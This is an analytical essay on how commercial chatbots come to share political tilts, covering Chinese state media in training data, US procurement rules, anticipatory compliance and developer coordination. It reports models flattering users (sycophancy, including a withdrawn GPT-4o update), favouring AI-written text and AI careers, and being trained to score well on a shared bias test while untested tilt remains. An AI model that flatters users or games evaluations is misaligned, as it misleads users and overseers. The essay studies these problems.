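Each company's larger model had the larger gap, so there is no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models grow. Some models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. There was no clear pattern for the United States and Britain.

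These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model could reach 88% through small differences in tone. DeepSeek-R1 gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o did on 99% of the questions, whichever language the researchers used. So American models that learn from Chinese text still lean less towards Beijing than at least one model made under China's content rules.

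The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with real ones that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. It used 822 from WildChat, a set of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again answered more favourably in Chinese. The researchers estimated that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics, but nearly half of those in their sample were requests to write something, such as a school essay, so a tilted answer may reach people who never used the chatbot.

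### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the question beyond China. It covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, because local media in such countries should supply much of the text in that language. The sample includes Vietnam, Hungary and Sweden but not France, because so many French speakers live elsewhere.

The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country's government, institutions and politicians, once in the national language and once in English. AI judges chose the more favourable of each pair of answers. The researchers then compared the results with each country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

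The less free a country's press was, the more often the answer in its own language was the favourable one. In the countries with the freest media, the models either showed little difference between languages or were slightly more critical in the national language. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern in a repeat with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries.

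This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from Sweden in many other ways. Some other explanations fit the results poorly. If Vietnamese answers were just more polite than English ones, they should also be more favorable to other countries. But when the researchers asked about the United States and China, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favorable to China. The main result also held with other measures of media freedom, and largely held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

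A free press could produce part of the pattern without any propaganda. Newspapers that compete for readers publish a lot of bad news about their own governments, so a model may be more critical of Sweden's government in Swedish because Swedish journalists are. Media control would still matter in that case, because it removes criticism as well as adding praise.

### Nine newer models

The models in the original audits date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers have since tested nine more from five developers, and *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, gives results for GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, and DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. Newer releases have replaced several of these nine.

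All nine models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro only because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. In a test for Vals AI, Ozerov found the same effect in most models.

Six AI models, rather than one, now judge each pair of answers. The researchers also leave out any question that a model refused in either language, because a refusal usually loses to a real answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions, so their results omit some of the subjects on which they are most cautious. The judges come from the same five developers as the models they judge, and could share a blind spot. In the original audit, though, correcting the AI judges' results with human ratings hardly changed them.

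Models from four American developers and one Chinese developer thus shift in the same direction when a user switches to Chinese. An auditor who only compared the nine models' Chinese answers with each other would miss most of that shift, because the models share it. The researchers found it by comparing each model's answers in Chinese with its own answers in another language.

### Where the causal chain is weakest

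The argument has three steps. Official text gets into training datasets, commercial models learn from it, and what they learn tilts their answers. The researchers observed the first step directly in CulturaX and inferred the second from phrases the models had memorised. Their evidence for the third is an experiment on a small open model and audits that found the expected pattern in commercial ones.

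The language audits are also experiments, but they vary the question rather than the training text, so they show that asking in Chinese changes the answer but not why. Testing the whole chain would require training two copies of a commercial model, one with official text and one without. Only a developer could do that, and it would be very expensive. A fair test would also need the text that censors had removed.

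One rival explanation is that people who write in Chinese often have a higher opinion of China's government than people who write in English. Consistent with this, Llama's answers also became more favourable after training on ordinary Chinese web pages. The scripted articles had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on similar topics, so the wording of official scripts seems to matter. But the experiment can't separate honest opinion on the ordinary pages from opinion shaped by censorship.

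A model may also adapt its answers to the user or to local law. It could infer from a question in Chinese that the user is Chinese and give the answer such a user would probably want. A report from the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta, gives some evidence that models respond to law. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes the Board's test of ten models from American and Chinese developers. The models refused 34% of requests to criticise the governments of five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where those laws don't apply. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

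A model can decline to write a leaflet because it has learned about Thai law, without having absorbed any praise for the king. The text-supply explanation accounts better for favourable answers to plain questions of fact or opinion than for refusals like this. I think the six studies make it likely that official text causes part of the difference between languages in commercial models, but they don't show how large that part is.

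Waight and colleagues believe that state-controlled media's influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional, and Osmonbekov reports no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated American developers. Now that this route is public, governments have a reason to use it on purpose. Readers would find it hard to notice. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, said in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A chatbot's answer doesn't carry the publisher's name that readers would see on a state newspaper.

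Developers could make the problem harder to detect without solving it. For instance, if a company translated every question into English before the model answered, the gap between languages would disappear. Outsiders would lose the main sign they can measure, but the official text would still be in the training data.

### Could English-language sources do the same?

A common objection is that this research treats English as neutral. The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs* argues that the researchers' criteria for Chinese propaganda also fit American narratives in English-language sources. Waight and colleagues partly agree. They say any institution that publishes enough consistently worded text could influence models, and they name companies, interest groups and religious denominations as examples.

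Researchers expect state-controlled media to influence models most in a language that has little training text and belongs mostly to one country. English is the opposite case, because competing publishers in many countries write in it and no single government controls what the English-language web contains about its own record. But English makes up most of the training text for many models, so a view common among English-language publishers could influence answers in every language.

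The researchers found a similar pattern on a subject unrelated to propaganda. They collected childhood vaccination schedules from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive a particular dose. The models gave the American age in 65% to 78% of cases, partly because many countries recommend the same ages as the United States. But even where the local recommendation was different, the models gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time.

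Local text still had some influence. In countries whose schedules differ from the American one, GPT-4o gave the correct local age about 17% of the time when nearly all of the language's speakers lived in that country, and 8% when only 60% did. So a parent who asked in a small national language would usually have got another country's answer.

This shows that American information can dominate answers in other languages, but not that the same happens with political opinions. A vaccination age is a single number, and models may repeat the American one just because they have seen it most often. The closest political evidence comes from Ceron and colleagues, who found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in three separate training collections, an imbalance that didn't require government coordination. They found a similar lean in the models' stances.

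The language audits can't settle the question, because they measure only differences between languages. On questions about the United States, the Chinese and English answers were about equally favourable overall. That could mean the models have no pro-American tilt, or that they have the same one in both languages. Comparing Chinese with Spanish instead of English doesn't help if Spanish answers share the tilt.

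Researchers could repeat the extra-training experiment with US government statements and, for comparison, independent reporting on the same events. Waight and colleagues did not do this, and the result would be harder to interpret than the Chinese result. They chose Llama 2 partly because it had been trained on almost no Chinese state media, which gave them a nearly clean starting point. Any model that can answer questions in English has already been trained on a great deal of American text.

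## Pressure from governments and customers without a content mandate

The United States has no law like China's requiring every public chatbot to uphold particular values. But the federal government buys a lot of AI, and since July 2025 it has set conditions on the political content of what it buys. Developers compete for its business, so its preferences could push their models in the same direction. Ordinary users can have a similar effect, because they like chatbots that agree with them.

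### What the order and the memorandum require

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
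- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The ban on developers covers only what they do on purpose. If a model picks up a lean from web text, as Ceron and colleagues' results suggest can happen, it may not be neutral even though its developer has encoded nothing. A developer can also satisfy the transparency part of the principle by publishing the model's system instructions, specifications or test results. Read literally, the principle would allow some slant as long as users can find out about it.

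On 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

Every vendor must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. When the use calls for it, for example when the public will talk to the chatbot, an agency can also request the system instructions, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of any bias tests.

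It can also ask about changes the vendor made to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The answer could reveal a tilt that China, or perhaps California, required. The list has no item for changes made to please the federal government itself.

The memorandum suggests both paired-prompt tests, which can find a tilt even if every model has it, and software that compares answers across models, which would miss a shared tilt.

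Agencies should make these requirements "material" to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. If an agency ends the contract after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. According to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026), the word "material" could also expose a vendor to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover triple damages and a penalty for each improper invoice.

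Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum exempts national security systems, although the budget office encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It also exempts models under free, open-source licences, which agencies should still check, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance "relatively limited" because it bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure.

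The disclosures may not reveal much. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that the memorandum classifies system instructions as part of development rather than evaluation, which assumes that reading the instructions is enough. But Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions even though its published instructions did not mention him.

### What agencies have demanded since

The Department of Energy went further than the memorandum in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), dated 8 May. Its contract clause requires that a system "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The standard applies to results, so an unintended lean could violate it. The contractor must test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and correct at its own expense any material bias the government identifies. If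 it fails to do so in time, the department can withhold payment and record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation, which could hurt its next bid. The clause does not yet cover the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the rest of the government can use, moved in the opposite direction. It began with the strict terms of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft published in March, and ended with much weaker ones:

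| Version | Neutrality | Effort required | Foreign AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Neutral and nonpartisan, with DEI named as a dogma | "Commercial efforts" | Banned |
| June 2026 draft | Neutral, nonpartisan and free of "ideological dogmas" | Contractor must ensure it | Ban removed |
| Final clause, September 2026 | Accuracy and objectivity only | "Reasonable efforts" | US systems preferred; changes made for foreign governments disclosed |

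The March draft gave the government the right to test a model at any time for "unsolicited ideological content" with its own benchmarks, and to keep those benchmarks secret. It also barred models from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Companies differ in what their models refuse, so this would have removed one difference between their products for the government.

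*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments on the June draft. A coalition of contractors objected that firms which only operate or resell someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The data company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, with a neutrality standard that Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes as substantially relaxed. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations. Formal rulemaking is still to follow. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can still test for unsolicited ideological content and suspend a model at any time. If it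 ends a contract for cause, the contractor's share of the removal costs cannot exceed 25% of the order.

### A correction or a new tilt?

The administration argues that the models were already biased and that the government should not pay for that bias. The order cites three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. A third produced an answer saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and it applies only to models that agencies buy.

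Surveys support the premise better than these examples, each of which concerns a single model and might reflect one developer's mistake. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats in the Stanford study of 24 models saw a left-leaning slant. If only Republicans had seen it, the result could have reflected their own politics. A buyer who wants to serve citizens of both parties has some reason to object to a product that both see as slanted.

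Critics accept that governments should check models for bias, but they dispute who should decide what counts as bias. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that people will always dispute the criteria for political bias and truthfulness, so a rule based on them turns federal contracting into a way to discipline developers whose models support progressive goals. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause still leaves officials a little room to coerce a vendor, though much less than the drafts did.

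The choice of test alone could decide whether a model passes. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss questionnaire on political attitudes and real Swiss referendums. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and steadily less with parties further right (mean correlation of −0.77). On the referendums, they agreed most with two parties nearer the centre. Two of the models voted "no" on 83% to 94% of the proposals, about equally often on progressive and conservative ones. An official using the questionnaire would find a left-wing bias in models that would look centrist, or merely averse to change, on the referendums.

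A vague rule can produce a tilt if officials enforce it unevenly, but need not if they are even-handed. For example, if officials complain when an answer seems too hostile to the president but never when one seems too friendly, a vendor that can't tell exactly where the limit lies will make its answers friendlier than necessary to be safe. Its competitors face the same officials and have the same reason to do this, so comparing their models might not reveal the tilt.

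The direction of such a tilt would depend on who is in office. The order's supporters might dislike the same clause under a later president who regarded different opinions as dogma.

### Adjusting before anyone asks

Anticipatory compliance is when a company guesses what officials want and changes its product before they order it to or complain. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that if a firm expects a model friendlier to the government to win faster approval or an advantage in a contract, it will bias the model on its own initiative.

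The government can help or hurt AI companies in several ways. Four leading AI companies signed Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in 2025. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases. In August 2025, a few weeks after the order, GSA added products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its main purchasing list. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* quotes a GSA official saying the agency was looking for models with "freedom from ideological bias".

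In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits that Anthropic placed on the use of its models. The administration ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and GSA ended the agreement that let the whole government buy it, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026). Although the dispute was not about political answers, a rival could reasonably conclude that quarreling with one department might lose it the business of the others too.

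Anticipatory compliance is hard to prove because there is no instruction to find. A model's answers might change because the company guessed what the government wanted, sincerely tried to be fair, or changed its technique. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) believe that companies' choices reflect both their leaders' own aims and "the prevailing political headwinds". They also quote similar public goals from several companies. Anthropic wants Claude to be politically even-handed, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to have no political bias in any direction, and Meta's Llama team wanted its models to explain both sides of a dispute. A company could adopt any of these goals on principle or out of prudence.

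Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team because the government bodies best placed to examine leading models all belong to the executive branch. Those bodies have little incentive to look for a model that favours the president, though they have good reason to look for one that favours China or its own maker.

### Have the models changed since the order?

The order has not removed the left-leaning results. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied too much to distinguish this average from zero.

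The Washington Post got a similar result in June 2026. The order had made some Democrats fear a tilt to the right, Schaul (2026) writes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Most of the models tested still leaned left, and GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, leaned left more often than not. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases.

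These figures may exaggerate the lean in normal use. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* criticizes the Post for making the models answer in 30 words or fewer, and reports that ChatGPT usually gave both sides when asked under more realistic conditions.

A model can lean left and still have moved to the right, so a single test cannot show whether it has shifted. *Changing Tunes* asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed generally neutral but drifted to the right by a small but growing amount. The shifts often coincided with new versions, and the models hedged more over time.

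Anticipatory compliance would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. All three companies were on GSA's purchasing list in August 2025, so the study lacks a comparison group of developers with no interest in federal contracts. If those developers' models drifted equally far, the order would be an unlikely cause.

Before the order, researchers at two Chinese universities had already found a drift to the right between versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and suggested several technical causes, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's political views are shifting right, a new analysis finds*.

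AI Watchman, Metaxa and Engler's weekly monitoring project, has detected shorter changes. It found that GPT-4.1 may have refused substantially more requests about Israel in August 2025, during the war in Gaza. The next month, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion pills, GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion, then returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler say this evidence cannot prove a cause. The timing might reflect a decision inside the company, but because the project tracks hundreds of topics, a few increases in refusals will coincide with political events by chance.

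There is therefore evidence of a small change but no evidence that the order caused it. A better test would compare the version of a model that agencies use with the version the public uses. GSA's March draft covered systems "as deployed and configured for government users", so a vendor could have complied by adding instructions only to the government version. Outsiders can't easily test that version.

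### Letters from officials, and what the courts have settled

Officials can also pressure companies without buying anything. In July 2025, two weeks before the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal documents and raised possible violations of the state's consumer-protection law.

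Such a letter can influence a company even if the state would lose in court. Answering it costs money and may expose internal messages, while changing how a chatbot ranks presidents costs almost nothing. Every company that received the letter could quietly make that change.

American courts have settled that officials may criticise private companies and try to persuade them, but may not coerce them in order to punish or suppress someone else's views. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent booksellers' suppliers lists of objectionable books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Court unanimously reaffirmed the rule against coercion in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Most cases therefore depend on whether a request contained a threat.

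The courts have not settled how the rule applies to quiet pressure on technology companies. Missouri itself had sued the Biden administration for pressing social media platforms to remove posts. As Dillingham and colleagues recount, an appeals court found that the White House had unconstitutionally coerced the platforms, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

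Standing would be an even greater obstacle in a case of anticipatory compliance. To have standing, a plaintiff must trace an injury to something the government did. A user who received a tilted answer would have to show that officials caused the tilt, even though the company may have acted on a guess about what they wanted. The company could trace the harm more easily but has little reason to sue a government customer it is trying to please.

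A purchasing condition is harder to challenge than a threat, because a government has wide freedom to choose what it buys. It has less freedom to use its money to control what a recipient says elsewhere, as the Supreme Court held in a 2013 case about grants to groups fighting AIDS abroad. By that reasoning, a condition on the model an agency uses is easier to defend than one on the chatbot the same company offers the public. It is also uncertain how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech.

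### What users reward

Customers can tilt models without writing any rules. During post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict which one they will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a common formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

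Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but A agrees with the user and B does not, and people choose A 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If the answers don't differ in any other way and the chatbot always gives the one with the higher score, it will agree with the user every time, even though people chose the agreeing answer only 60% of the time.

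Developers hire different people to compare answers, but most people like to hear that they are right. Models from different developers can therefore all learn to agree with users, even if the developers share no data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this habit in five AI assistants. They also examined a set of human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose.

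In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the tilt is common to the industry. The study compared people's answers to requests for personal advice with those of 11 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did.

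One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster about half the time. An auditor who compared the models only with each other would have found that some flatter more than others, but not that the typical model flatters more than people do.

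The human baseline has its own bias, since Reddit users enjoy judging strangers and may be harsher than a friend would be. Human approval of these posts was also zero by design, so the gap is larger than it would be on ordinary conflicts. But the models also endorsed users more often in the other question sets, including some in which the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that made its chatbot less flattering could therefore lose users to competitors, which helps explain why the tilt persists across the industry.

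Unlike the other tilts, flattery has a political direction that depends on the user. A model might agree with a conservative about taxes and then with a socialist. An auditor who asks neutrally worded questions would miss this, but a paired-prompt test that changes only the user's stated politics could reveal it.

Official pressure can counter a shared tilt as well as create one. In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of states wrote to leading AI companies demanding safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers.

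### Do the models favour AI itself?

All AI developers, even fierce competitors, gain if people think well of AI. Finke and Casper's test of corporate loyalty could not detect a shared tilt in favor of AI, but three other studies used human choices, real salaries or human-written text for comparison.

In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films, where a person had described one item and a language model had described the other. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open-weight models, tended to choose the item that a model had described. To check whether the AI descriptions were simply better, the researchers also asked 13 people to choose. The people favoured the AI descriptions less strongly than the models did, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few people.

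*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written themselves to ones written by people, even when the quality was similar. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Part of this tilt is specific to each developer, because each model favours its own writing. But people who write without AI could be at the same disadvantage whichever model the employer buys.

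*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) is the most direct test of models' opinions about AI. When users asked for advice, such as what to study or invest in, the models recommended AI-related options disproportionately often, and the commercial models did so almost every time. The models also overestimated salaries in AI jobs relative to closely matched jobs outside AI, and commercial models did so by 10 percentage points more than open-weight ones.

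The salary result is stronger evidence of a tilt than the advice, because salary estimates can be checked against actual salaries, while studying AI may be sensible advice. The result does not show that companies trained their models to promote AI, since a model could absorb enthusiasm about AI in pretraining from the web, where it is common. The gap between commercial and open-weight models may mean that something else contributes, but the two groups also differ in size and training.

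None of the three studies tested whether models' answers favour the industry on policy issues such as copyright, liability for harm or limits on data centres. A researcher could ask models from many companies about such laws and compare their answers with those of the public and of independent experts. Because people disagree about these laws, a difference would show that the models lean one way but would not prove them wrong.

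## Agreement, common standards and copying among developers

Developers can also come to share a tilt through one another, without pressure from any government or customer. Suppose the chatbots of four rival companies all begin to treat the same senator leniently. The companies' executives may have agreed on this, or each company may have decided alone because the senator chairs the committee that oversees the industry. All four may have tuned their models to the same bias test, which doesn't detect this kind of leniency, or three of them may have trained their models on the fourth one's answers.

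The chatbots' answers could look the same in all four cases, so an auditor can't find the cause just by reading them. The remedy depends on the cause, since a court can stop an agreement but can't repair a flaw in a popular test.

### What developers have agreed on

The largest developers cooperate in public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research and share information about risks, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In the same month, seven companies made safety promises at the White House. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These promises mostly concern dangerous capabilities, security and testing. The White House promises include research on harmful bias, but neither set includes a promise to favour anyone.

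There is no public evidence that AI developers have agreed to favour a party or viewpoint. The agreement alleged in a current antitrust case concerns the speed of AI development.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California. They argue that an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly is illegal and makes a subscription worth less.

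The subscribers' complaint relies on public statements rather than leaked emails or confidential witnesses, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written in an essay that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers treat this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down on its own.

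The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, and the subscribers opposed both moves, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in November that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate. That ruling does not decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

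Antitrust experts disagree about how to judge an agreement among AI developers to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its motive. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replies that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and is lawful.

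Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI companies but saw value in guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

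Mondaq also describes a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical details of cyberattacks but does not extend that permission to prices or strategic plans. AI companies could similarly exchange warnings about dangerous behaviour without discussing how their models should answer political questions.

A European case more closely resembles an agreement on tilt. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The carmakers had agreed not to compete on quality, rather than price, as companies would if they agreed to slant their chatbots. Daimler, one of the carmakers, paid no fine because it had told the Commission about the agreement.

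### Why a secret agreement is hard to keep

Any member can expose a secret agreement, as Daimler did. Suppose each of n companies has a chance q of exposing it in a given year, through a whistleblower, a leak or a confession, and that these chances are independent. The probability that the secret lasts t years is then

(1 − q)^(nt)

If q is 5%, this gives:

| Members | Secret lasts one year | Secret lasts five years |
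|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 81% | 36% |
| 8 | 66% | 13% |

The 5% is only an illustration. The chance would be lower if few people in each company had to know, as with the one employee whom xAI blamed for changing Grok's instructions. But hiding a tilt in a model's training would probably involve more people and leave more records.

Members also have a reason to cheat. If customers dislike the tilt, a company that drops it can win some of them from every rival. Let g be what the agreement is worth to one company, and s what it would gain from each of the other n − 1 companies by cheating. It has a reason to stay only if

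g > (n − 1)s

so a larger group needs a larger reward to hold together. The temptation to break ranks is strong in this industry even when restraint is public. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, the Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports.

But a company that cheats by dropping the tilt might not be rewarded for it. Customers may not notice the tilt, or may like it. And if they judge chatbots by comparing them, the one company that has dropped the tilt will look biased.

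A content mandate such as China's avoids the weaknesses of a secret agreement. The rule is public, so nobody can destroy it by revealing it. A secret agreement with as many members as China has nationally filed AI services (1,245) would have only a 29% chance of lasting a year if each member had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in that time. The regulator can also punish each company that disobeys, however many others there are, and a company that wins customers by answering freely would lose them if officials suspended its service.

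An auditor who finds the same tilt in dozens of companies' models should look for a rule, a shared body of text or a shared test before suspecting a conspiracy.

### The same decision without contact

Companies can act alike without discussing it. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* uses four carmakers to explain how this differs from an agreement. Each can decide on its own to add a safety feature before it builds its next car, but if they all agree not to make faster cars for several years, they may be breaking the law. American courts do not treat similar behaviour as proof of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for staying out.

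AI developers have many reasons to make similar choices. They answer to the same officials, and their users reward the same flattery. They hire one another's staff and have bought training data from some of the same contractors, such as Scale AI, which has worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta. A tilt that arises this way can outlast a secret agreement because there is no agreement for anyone to leak or break. The emails between the companies might not mention it at all.

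### One bias test for everyone

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political bias, along with the questions and grading instructions, so that other developers could use it. The test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair come from opposing political sides, such as the Democratic and Republican positions on healthcare. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades whether both requests received equally good help, whether the answers acknowledged the other side, and whether the tested model refused.

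On a paired-prompt test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Tests of this kind can detect a tilt that every company's models share.

Anthropic calls for a "shared standard for measuring political bias" and offers its test as a starting point. A shared standard would let outsiders compare companies on equal terms, and no company could pick the test on which it looks best. The danger comes when companies also train their models to score well on it. A model's tilt then has two parts:

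tilt = part the test detects + part the test misses

Training a model against a test for tilt reduces the tilt that the test measures and may leave the rest untouched. Companies that all use the same test can therefore get excellent scores and still share the same tilt. If each company uses a different test, the remaining tilts are likely to differ, and one company's test can detect a tilt that another's missed.

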